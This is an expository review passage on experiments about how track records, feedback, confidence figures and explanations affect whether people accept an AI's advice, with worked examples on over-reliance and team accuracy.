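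When the two experiments are combined, with more weight on the more precise one, feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.29 standard deviations for people without a chart and by about 0.24 for people who saw the chart for the couple. On the strict either-or view, the second figure should be zero, which fits these data poorly. The milder version is still possible, because the combined margin of error allows the chart to have removed up to about two-thirds of feedback's effect.

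The experiments have two other limitations. All participants worked with the same fairly good AI, so the experiments compare people who could see a good record with people who could not, and do not show what happens when the record is bad. The first experiment's feedback screen also showed the person's score next to the AI's. For a couple that did match, someone who estimated 51% scored 0.76, while the AI, which estimated 72%, scored 0.92. People may therefore have moved towards the AI partly because they learned how poor their own estimates were.

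The charts were also weak explanations. No one reported trouble understanding the AI, but knowing that an attractiveness rating mattered doesn't let anyone verify that two strangers will meet again. People can check sums like the one about boron and fluorine, and a chatbot can give arguments for its answer in conversation. Feedback may matter less when people get explanations like those.

### Why acceptance rose more than accuracy

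Feedback improved people's final estimates less than it raised their acceptance of the AI's recommendations. It reduced their average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the improvement could have been due to chance. Accuracy improved less partly because someone who follows an AI more closely does better on the couples it gets right but worse on the couples it gets wrong, which cancels some of the gain.

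Ahn and colleagues offer another explanation, that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Their analysis kept weights above 1, where a person goes further than the AI suggested, and below 0, where a person moves away from its advice. With feedback, overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases, and contradicting the advice rose from 3.2% to 6.6%.

To see how these reactions affect accuracy, suppose a person first puts the chance of a second date at 50%, the AI's estimate is 75%, and couples like this one match 75% of the time. The bonuses follow the experiment's payment formula.

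| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Error if they match | Error if they don't | Average error | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (follows the AI) | 1 | 25 points | 75 points | 37.5 points | 40.6 cents |
| 90% (overshoots) | 1.6 | 10 points | 90 points | 30 points | 39.5 cents |
| 40% (contradicts) | −0.4 | 60 points | 40 points | 55 points | 34.5 cents |

Contradicting the AI worsens results on both measures. Overshooting produces more very small errors and more very large ones, the pattern Ahn and colleagues found in the feedback group. But in this example it lowers the average error and costs the person only about a cent. This fits the researchers' own results, in which the benefit of the advice kept growing until people moved about twice as far as the AI suggested, and only then began to fall. So the harm probably came from contradiction and extreme overshooting, and mild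 overshooting may have done none.

The researchers also found that when people moved towards the AI's prediction and feedback then showed that their first estimate had been better, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple. People without feedback, who couldn't know that the AI had made their estimate worse, showed no such drop. So after one bad experience, people tended to discount an AI that was still better than they were on average.

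### Accuracy and explanations in criminal cases

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They made the AI highly accurate for some participants but not for others, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract.

Kahr and colleagues found that people trusted and relied on the accurate AI more, even though they were shown explanations. Their trust in it also grew over the 20 cases. A replication gave similar results. These results count against the strict either-or view.

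The human-like explanations raised reliance only when the AI was accurate. This is nearly the reverse of the either-or view, because the more appealing kind of explanation widened the gap in reliance between a good AI and a poor one. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier paper on the same task, reports the same pattern for trust. Perhaps people gave a well-worded explanation more credit when the AI had already been accurate, or perhaps human-like reasons sounded convincing only when they led to a sensible sentence.

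It's also uncertain how much of the effect of accuracy came from the record, because a more accurate AI gives better advice in each case as well as having a better record. A participant who thought a theft deserved about a year in prison might ignore an AI that suggested fifteen, without remembering its earlier advice. The growth of trust over time is better evidence that people were learning from experience, and Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier rounds correlated with trust in later ones. Neither result completely separates the effect of the record from the effect of the current advice's quality.

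### What people hear about an AI and what they see it do

People can learn an AI's track record from a stated figure or from their own experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguished an AI's stated accuracy, which the researchers announced on the basis of earlier tests, from its observed accuracy, which people saw for themselves. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the AI's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy could also depend on what people then observed, so the two effects don't simply add together.

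Confidence figures let researchers compare evidence about an AI in general with evidence about one particular answer. Like an explanation, a statement that an AI is 90% sure of a prediction concerns the case at hand, though it gives no reasons for the prediction. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied an AI's confidence, its stated accuracy and its observed accuracy. Participants made 40 predictions about speed dates, in two blocks of 20, and saw the AI's answer and confidence each time before giving a final answer.

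The AI's confidence affected how likely people thought it was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. Once people had seen the AI at work, its observed accuracy generally affected what they did more than its stated accuracy.

The gap between confidence and stated accuracy was less dramatic than this suggests, at least before people had seen the AI's results. The supplement to Rechkemmer and Yin's paper shows that confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's belief that the AI was right, against 1.6% for stated accuracy. For whether people switched to the AI's answer, confidence accounted for 0.5% of the variation and stated accuracy for 0.8%. Only the second was statistically significant, but both are tiny, so the difference between them is weak evidence that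 people prefer general information. People could believe a confident AI was probably right and still not act on it, which may be the more interesting result.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people rely too much on observed accuracy when it comes from only a few cases. An AI that is right 70% of the time in the long run will get between 12 and 16 right in about four out of five runs of 20 cases, and fewer or more in the rest. Someone who sees it get 11 right may form a very different opinion of it from someone who sees it get 17 right. If its makers have tested it on thousands of cases like the person's own, their accuracy figure deserves more weight than either run.

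### How people learn a record

The order of an AI's successes and failures can matter as much as their number. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr and colleagues had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases with the help of an AI that made occasional errors. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered.

An early error makes up a larger share of what a person has seen of an AI. If the AI's first answer is right and its second is wrong, it has been right half the time, while one error after a dozen right answers leaves it above 90%. So it's reasonable for people to react more strongly to early errors, as long as the effect fades as they see more answers. It may fade slowly. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that some first experiences anchored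 people's behaviour and led them to rely too much or too little for a while. People who were more familiar with an AI also tolerated its errors more, which the thesis notes may not always be appropriate.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied the timing of errors while keeping their number the same. Its 364 participants acted as military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. Apart from a control group that saw no errors, everyone saw one false alarm, either at the start, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by ordering an AI's outputs so that users see good ones last. They asked about trust only after the last image, so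 a late error was also the freshest in people's minds.

Errors also seem to count for more than successes. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research in which an AI that lost people's trust by making wrong decisions could not fully regain it by making the same number of right ones. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion.

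It can be rational to give an AI's mistakes more weight than its successes. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while a wrong answer divides them by 4 (40 ÷ 10), so it takes four right answers to make up for one mistake. People who expect more from an AI learn more from its errors and less from its successes.

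Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't always make people less willing to take its advice. In the speed-dating experiments, participants who received feedback saw the AI make mistakes but still accepted more of its advice overall than those who saw no results. They could compare its mistakes with their own, which may have made them more forgiving. Reliance also didn't decline over the 20 criminal cases.

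### When people can't see the results

Outside experiments, people often don't find out whether an AI was right. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin, who found that people with little feedback tend to judge an AI's reliability by how often it agrees with them.

How well this works depends on the person's own accuracy. The figures below assume that each question has two options and that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

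| | Agreement with an AI that is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is right 90% of the time | 74% | 58% |
| Person who is right 60% of the time | 56% | 52% |

The expert can tell the better AI from the worse one fairly easily. For the novice, the two AIs' rates of agreement differ by only four percentage points, which would take a very long time to notice. So agreement is least informative for the people who most need to know whether to follow the AI. It can even make a worse AI look better, if that AI makes the same mistakes as the person and so agrees with them more often than a better AI would.

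Park and colleagues cite evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Someone who judges an AI this way may come to believe it has a good record without checking its answers or its reasoning.

Sometimes people see a result but can't tell who caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people who played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft and two AI advisers. Once a minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and the other how many to use for attack. The players saw their score at the end of each round, after up to seven minutes of decisions.

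Players did best when they sent out their defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defence. Parakh and Feigh infer from how people played that they often blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser. They also mention that players may have thought they had lost for lack of defenders and held aircraft back for that reason. That would be a mistake about the game more than a judgement about either AI.

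The game's design shows that a record of results can be misleading. It paired easy rounds with poorly trained advisers and harder rounds with fully trained ones. Scores were generally better in the easy rounds, so a player who judged the advisers only by the score would have had reason to prefer the worse ones.

### When reasons change how people read the record

An explanation can affect acceptance by changing how people interpret an AI's mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), asked students to judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even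 when this was unwarranted.

Unlike the charts for individual couples, the researchers' explanation covered the aid's general weakness and not any particular answer, so students could not have used it to tell whether the aid was right about the slide in front of them. It seems to have made the errors less alarming. Knowing why a machine failed can let a person treat the failure as limited instead of suspecting that the machine could fail anywhere.

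This is a problem for any account in which people weigh the record and the reasons separately. The students' reliance depended on the aid's errors, as the record view implies, but the same errors affected reliance differently once the students had an explanation for them. Ideally, people would use such an explanation to work out when to ignore the aid. If they use it only to excuse past errors, they will rely on the aid more without getting better at judging when to rely on it.

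### Unusual cases

A common objection to relying on an AI's record is that it reveals little about unusual cases. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Its overall record is 86%, which is close to its accuracy on ordinary cases but far above its accuracy on unusual ones. A person could keep a separate record for unusual cases, but would need to see about 200 cases to collect 20 of them, and an explanation might reveal the problem sooner.

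People can judge an AI's record by category when the categories are obvious, as the trivia teams did when they muted AIs by topic. Sorting tasks into easy and hard is less helpful, because today's AI systems fail at some things that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 people in the United States reacted to AI errors on easy and hard tasks. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

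Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They were deciding whether to delegate to the tool and had no explanation to go on. Average bids were 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

The record affected their bids, but not by much. Under the bidding rules, the best bid is the reward multiplied by the chance of success. If the earlier success rates carried over, the chance to use the tool was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. People had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have thought its record was a weaker guide to how it would do for them.

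Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, as earlier studies had suggested. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. So people seem to have responded more to the number of errors than to how surprising they were. However, these averages cover all the new diagrams, so they don't show whether someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid less for easy diagrams in particular, as someone with that more specific record should.

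*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) weakens the objection's case for explanations, because it suggests that they can make people worse at spotting an AI's mistakes in unusual cases. Participants priced apartments with help from a model that made large mistakes on those with odd layouts, and only some participants could see how the model worked. Those who could did not follow it more closely in general, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

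Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a similar problem in hiring. They gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI's rating of each. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. People departed further from the inaccurate ratings than from the accurate ones, so they could partly detect the errors by reading the CVs. But people who also saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who didn't.

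## The view that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the advice is right

The hiring experiment fits a third view, that explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's suggestions but hardly better at telling good ones from bad ones. One reason to expect this is that an AI can usually explain its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Most explanations also give only reasons for the AI's answer, so a reader with no other information sees no reasons against it.

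To test this view, researchers need to measure separately how often people accept right advice and wrong advice, with and without explanations. If explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, people should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong. If explanations only persuade, people should accept more of both. Either effect could improve decisions overall when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, because accepting more of its advice then helps even if they choose which advice to accept at random.

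### Explanations from an AI no more accurate than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and pointed out that the AI would have done better still on its own. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

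For their own experiments, they recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

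One group worked alone, and everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences that the researchers adapted from a test preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so they wrote matching arguments for the wrong ones. Participants learned the right answer after each question and earned more for accuracy.

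On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

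The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy, so they noticed the errors and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, a record of obvious errors can counteract the persuasive effect of explanations.

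Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that highlighted the words supporting the other answer as well when the AI was less confident than usual. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell in this less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often there, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so people who simply agreed with it less would have rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

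Participants in these experiments gave no first answer, so the results don't show how often the AI changed their minds.

### How explanations change people's minds

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, did ask for a first answer. Their 283 participants looked at the grades, finances and family background of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 11 of the 15 students, and gave a final answer for each. They got no feedback on the actual outcomes.

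One group saw no explanations. The others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the AI's prediction, through highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. These figures don't show whether explanations helped, because they combine all four groups, including the one without explanations. The results for particular formats are less encouraging.

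| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, people new to AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, people with experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, people with experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All participants | 48% | 34% |

Written explanations persuaded people new to AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Bar charts persuaded experienced people slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Highlighting gave people the same kind of information but had no clear effect on how often they switched, so the format seems to have mattered as well as the content.

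These comparisons are tentative, partly because the researchers had planned to study something else and did not run a statistical test on the split by experience. The groups also took part in two separate rounds. In the first, which had no explanations or highlighting, the researchers chose the AI's answers themselves. In the second, which had texts and bar charts, they used a simple statistical model held to the same accuracy. The two AIs may have been wrong about different students, and some wrong predictions are easier to believe than others.

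Many participants also read very little. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. They were therefore most likely to read explanations when the AI disagreed with them, which is also when explanations had the best chance of changing their minds.

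People do respond to what explanations contain. The trivia players favoured explanations that quoted the question, and Park and colleagues found that people favoured advisers that argued from the participants' own values. But people can respond to the content without using it to detect errors.

### Reading the reasons instead of the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not raise acceptance. The 208 participants used an AI to check eight claims, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict of true or false and its level of certainty. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. The AI was right about half the claims.

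One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its degree of certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. From the same window, everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
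| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance. People accepted both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often when given reasons for the verdict, as expected under the persuasion view, but slightly less often when given reasons for the certainty. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

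People who saw explanations clearly checked less. This may have been efficient, since they opened fewer documents and made about equally good decisions. But it could be dangerous if an explanation misrepresents a document, because someone who never opens the document won't find out. Caution was also easy in this setting, because participants could choose to do more research without actually having to do any.

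The experiment on nurses' rotas found a similar shift in attention. Sixteen hospital staff, twelve of them ward managers or their deputies, considered six AI suggestions with explanations and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of those without. Eye-tracking glasses showed that explanations raised the typical share of time people spent looking at the suggestions and reasons from 19% to 24%, and lowered the share they spent on the shift plan from 71% to 64%. They needed to look at the shift plan to check whether a suggestion made sense.

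Some of the explanations were as brief as "reduction of overstaffing", so there was little in them to evaluate. But if they worked as reassurance, as *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* suggests, it's odd that acceptance barely changed. Three of the 16 participants didn't notice the explanations, and an experiment that small could miss a modest effect. The researchers didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it's unclear whether looking less at the plan made anyone's decisions worse.

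### More confidence without more accuracy

An explanation can also affect how sure people are of an answer they have already chosen. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 27 master's students to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a short text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer at each stage. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

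| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy without raising their confidence.

The experiment doesn't show that explanations made people accept more suggestions, though. When the AI was right, the students' accuracy was 64.8% before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy stayed at 33.7%. The students saw the explanation after they had decided whether to adopt the AI's answer, which may have been too late to affect that decision. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from looking at the puzzle a third time. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group took a third look without an explanation.

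In a second experiment, 100 students saw everything at once. Those given written explanations chose the AI's answer 84% of the time when it was right, but found the right answer only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong. That 16% was the lowest among the four groups with AI help, although the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

### When explanations make checking easier

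The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests the opposite. They split 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right. One group saw the AI's probabilities for each option, which did not improve their accuracy. The table shows the results for the other three groups.

| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
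|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's own explanations, people did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Explanations should have this effect if they inform people, but not if they merely persuade them. People in this group also did better than the AI, which was right on 60% of the questions. However, the groups were small. The paper also prints identical test statistics for the differences in recovery and in accuracy, so at least one is probably a misprint.

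Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the question and may find the step that is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the reader first has to translate the words into shapes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general account. A person can accept an AI's answer with almost no effort, solve the problem alone, or check the answer. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. In many earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. If an explanation makes checking much easier, people should check more and accept fewer wrong answers.

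A simple example shows how this would work. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 40 cents on average. If careful checking always leads to the right answer, it earns 50 cents, so it is worth doing if the effort seems to cost less than 10 cents. A person for whom solving the problem alone feels like 20 cents' worth of effort will accept the AI's answer blindly. If an explanation cuts the effort to 5 cents, the same person will check. In general, checking is worthwhile when:

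effort of checking < reward for a right answer × (1 − AI's accuracy)

If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking gains the person only 2.5 cents, so they should skip the explanation even though it is easy to use. People might therefore use the AI's record to decide whether to read an explanation, and then use the explanation to decide whether to accept the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

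The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often. The large mazes took much more work to solve alone, so the highlighted route saved more effort.

The second experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace on the maze themselves. People given these directions over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route. The directions were no better than no explanation, even though they described the same kind of route.

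In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's errors even easier to spot by colouring the rest of the route blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fourth, people over-relied on the AI less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The fifth measured how much money people thought different explanations were worth. They valued explanations more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to use.

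These results are strong evidence that explanations don't inevitably lead to over-reliance. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Someone who carefully reads a list of the factors behind a prediction that a student will drop out still can't tell whether the student will graduate. Similarly, some of the chatbots tested by Jones and colleagues produced fluent arguments for wrong answers, with nothing to mark where the arguments failed.

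The account fits some of the other results well. In the fact-checking experiment, people could already check the AI easily by opening the documents, so explanations had little room to reduce over-reliance. The LSAT results are harder to explain. Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain from written explanations, while Cohen and colleagues found a large gain from explanations written by the AI. The two experiments used different AIs, questions, participants and explanations, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for the different results.

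### When more acceptance helps

Even an explanation that only persuades can improve people's decisions if the AI is more accurate than they are. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who answers first and then sees an AI's advice:

team accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

pH is the person's accuracy when working alone, and pAI is the AI's accuracy. HR, the hit rate, is how often the person accepts correct advice that contradicts their answer, and FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often they accept wrong advice that contradicts it. The first term covers cases where both the person and the AI are right, the second those where only the person is right and rejects the AI's advice, and the third those where only the AI is right and the person accepts its advice. The formula assumes that the person and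 the AI make errors independently, and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 75%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the person accepts the AI's advice 60% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The person's final answer is then right 73.5% of the time: 45% from cases where both were right at the start, 10.5% from cases where the person rejects wrong advice, and 18% from cases where the person accepts right advice. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, these figures become 45%, 7.5% and 24%, for a total of 76.5%. The team gets more answers right even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong, in the sense that both acceptance rates rose equally.

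The table applies the same rise in acceptance to people and AIs with different levels of accuracy.

| Person alone | AI alone | Team before the rise | Team after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

There is a simple rule behind these figures:

change in team accuracy = rise in both acceptance rates × (pAI − pH)

Accepting more advice helps when only the AI is right and hurts when only the person is right. The share of cases where only the AI is right exceeds the share where only the person is right by exactly the AI's accuracy minus the person's. This is true whether or not their errors are independent.

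The rule helps explain why earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions. In the hotel-review study that Bansal and colleagues cite, the AI was 36 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. If people accepted both correct and incorrect advice 20 points more often, their accuracy would rise by about seven points, even if they got no better at judging reviews. In the beer-review experiment, the AI was only two points more accurate than people, so the same increase in acceptance would add less than half a point.

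Explanations may raise acceptance of right and wrong advice by different amounts. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 75% of the time, only the AI is right in 30% of cases and only the person is right in 15%. The team therefore benefits if acceptance of wrong advice rises by less than twice as much as acceptance of right advice. All these calculations treat every error as equally serious.

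Berger and colleagues also analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, people accepted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%. Raising both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points would have improved accuracy by about 1.6 points, and accepting all the AI's advice would have improved it by about 3.5 points.

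People in these datasets might therefore have benefited from being persuaded a little more, but explanations did not reliably persuade them. Berger and colleagues examined another 16 experimental conditions with explanations, eight of them from Bansal and colleagues' review tasks. They found no clear overall pattern in how explanations, compared with advice alone, changed how readily people took advice or how well they told right advice from wrong. This counts against the persuasion view as a general rule.

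They found a larger gain from not showing people the AI's advice. In their alternative, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. But the method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

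### Explanations timed to a person's trust

If explanations can persuade people to accept more advice, showing explanations only to people who accept too little might help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public, who answered school science questions, and doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

For each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. It was right 71% of the time in most experiments and 64% of the time in a version that overstated its confidence.

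The ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers used two kinds of explanation to counteract this. When someone's trust was below 5, the AI gave a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds in advance. Other participants saw explanations for every answer or for none. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

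At moments of low trust, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and reduced inappropriate reliance (the sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates) by 9% to 38%. At moments of high trust, reasons for doubt reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%. The widely quoted 38% is the best result from several settings, and it covers only problems where the person's trust was low and the AI disagreed with their first answer.

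Explaining every answer worked less well, and the doctors became less accurate when every answer came with an explanation supporting it. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. If so, people track how reliable an AI's explanations are, as well as its answers.

The doctors' results also suggest that the timed explanations did more than persuade. At moments of low trust, doctors made better decisions when they saw a supporting explanation. A similar rise in their acceptance of right and wrong advice should not have helped them, because doctors working alone were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. People who doubt an AI may read its reasons more critically than people who trust it.

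The explanations may also have worked partly by slowing people down. When participants saw a supporting explanation, they had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown before its answer, did not help when trust was low.

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups but could not randomly assign moments of low trust, which also weakens the comparisons. Seeing explanations may change who later reports low trust, so the low-trust moments may come from different kinds of people in different groups.

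The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which helped 60 people answer the science questions. Half of them saw explanations timed to their trust. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44.4% in this group and 65.1% in the other. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42.4% in this group, compared with 56.4% in the other.

Outside an experiment, few people rate their trust or learn the outcome after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from what had happened in earlier problems, with limited success. The AI's accuracy on the last five problems correlated at only 0.35 with people's trust ratings, and the best method reached 0.51. If a system could estimate trust well, a company could misuse it to overcome justified doubts.

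The thresholds also don't depend on whether a person's trust is deserved. Someone who gives a 9 to an AI that is right 95% of the time would receive arguments against answers that are nearly all correct.

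## What people do when a persuasive case comes from an adviser with a bad record

Suppose an adviser has been wrong four times in a row and now argues well for its fifth answer. On the strict either-or view, people judge the argument and ignore the four mistakes, so they should accept the fifth answer about as often as they would from an adviser that had always been right. If the record matters throughout, the mistakes should count against the adviser about as much as they would if it had given no argument. If explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, the argument should lead some people to accept the answer even if it is wrong. The second and third predictions can both be true, but the first contradicts the second.

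Jones and colleagues created this situation in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so easy to get wrong that people got about half of them right on average, no better than guessing. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It goes down, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test gave that answer. Another described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9.

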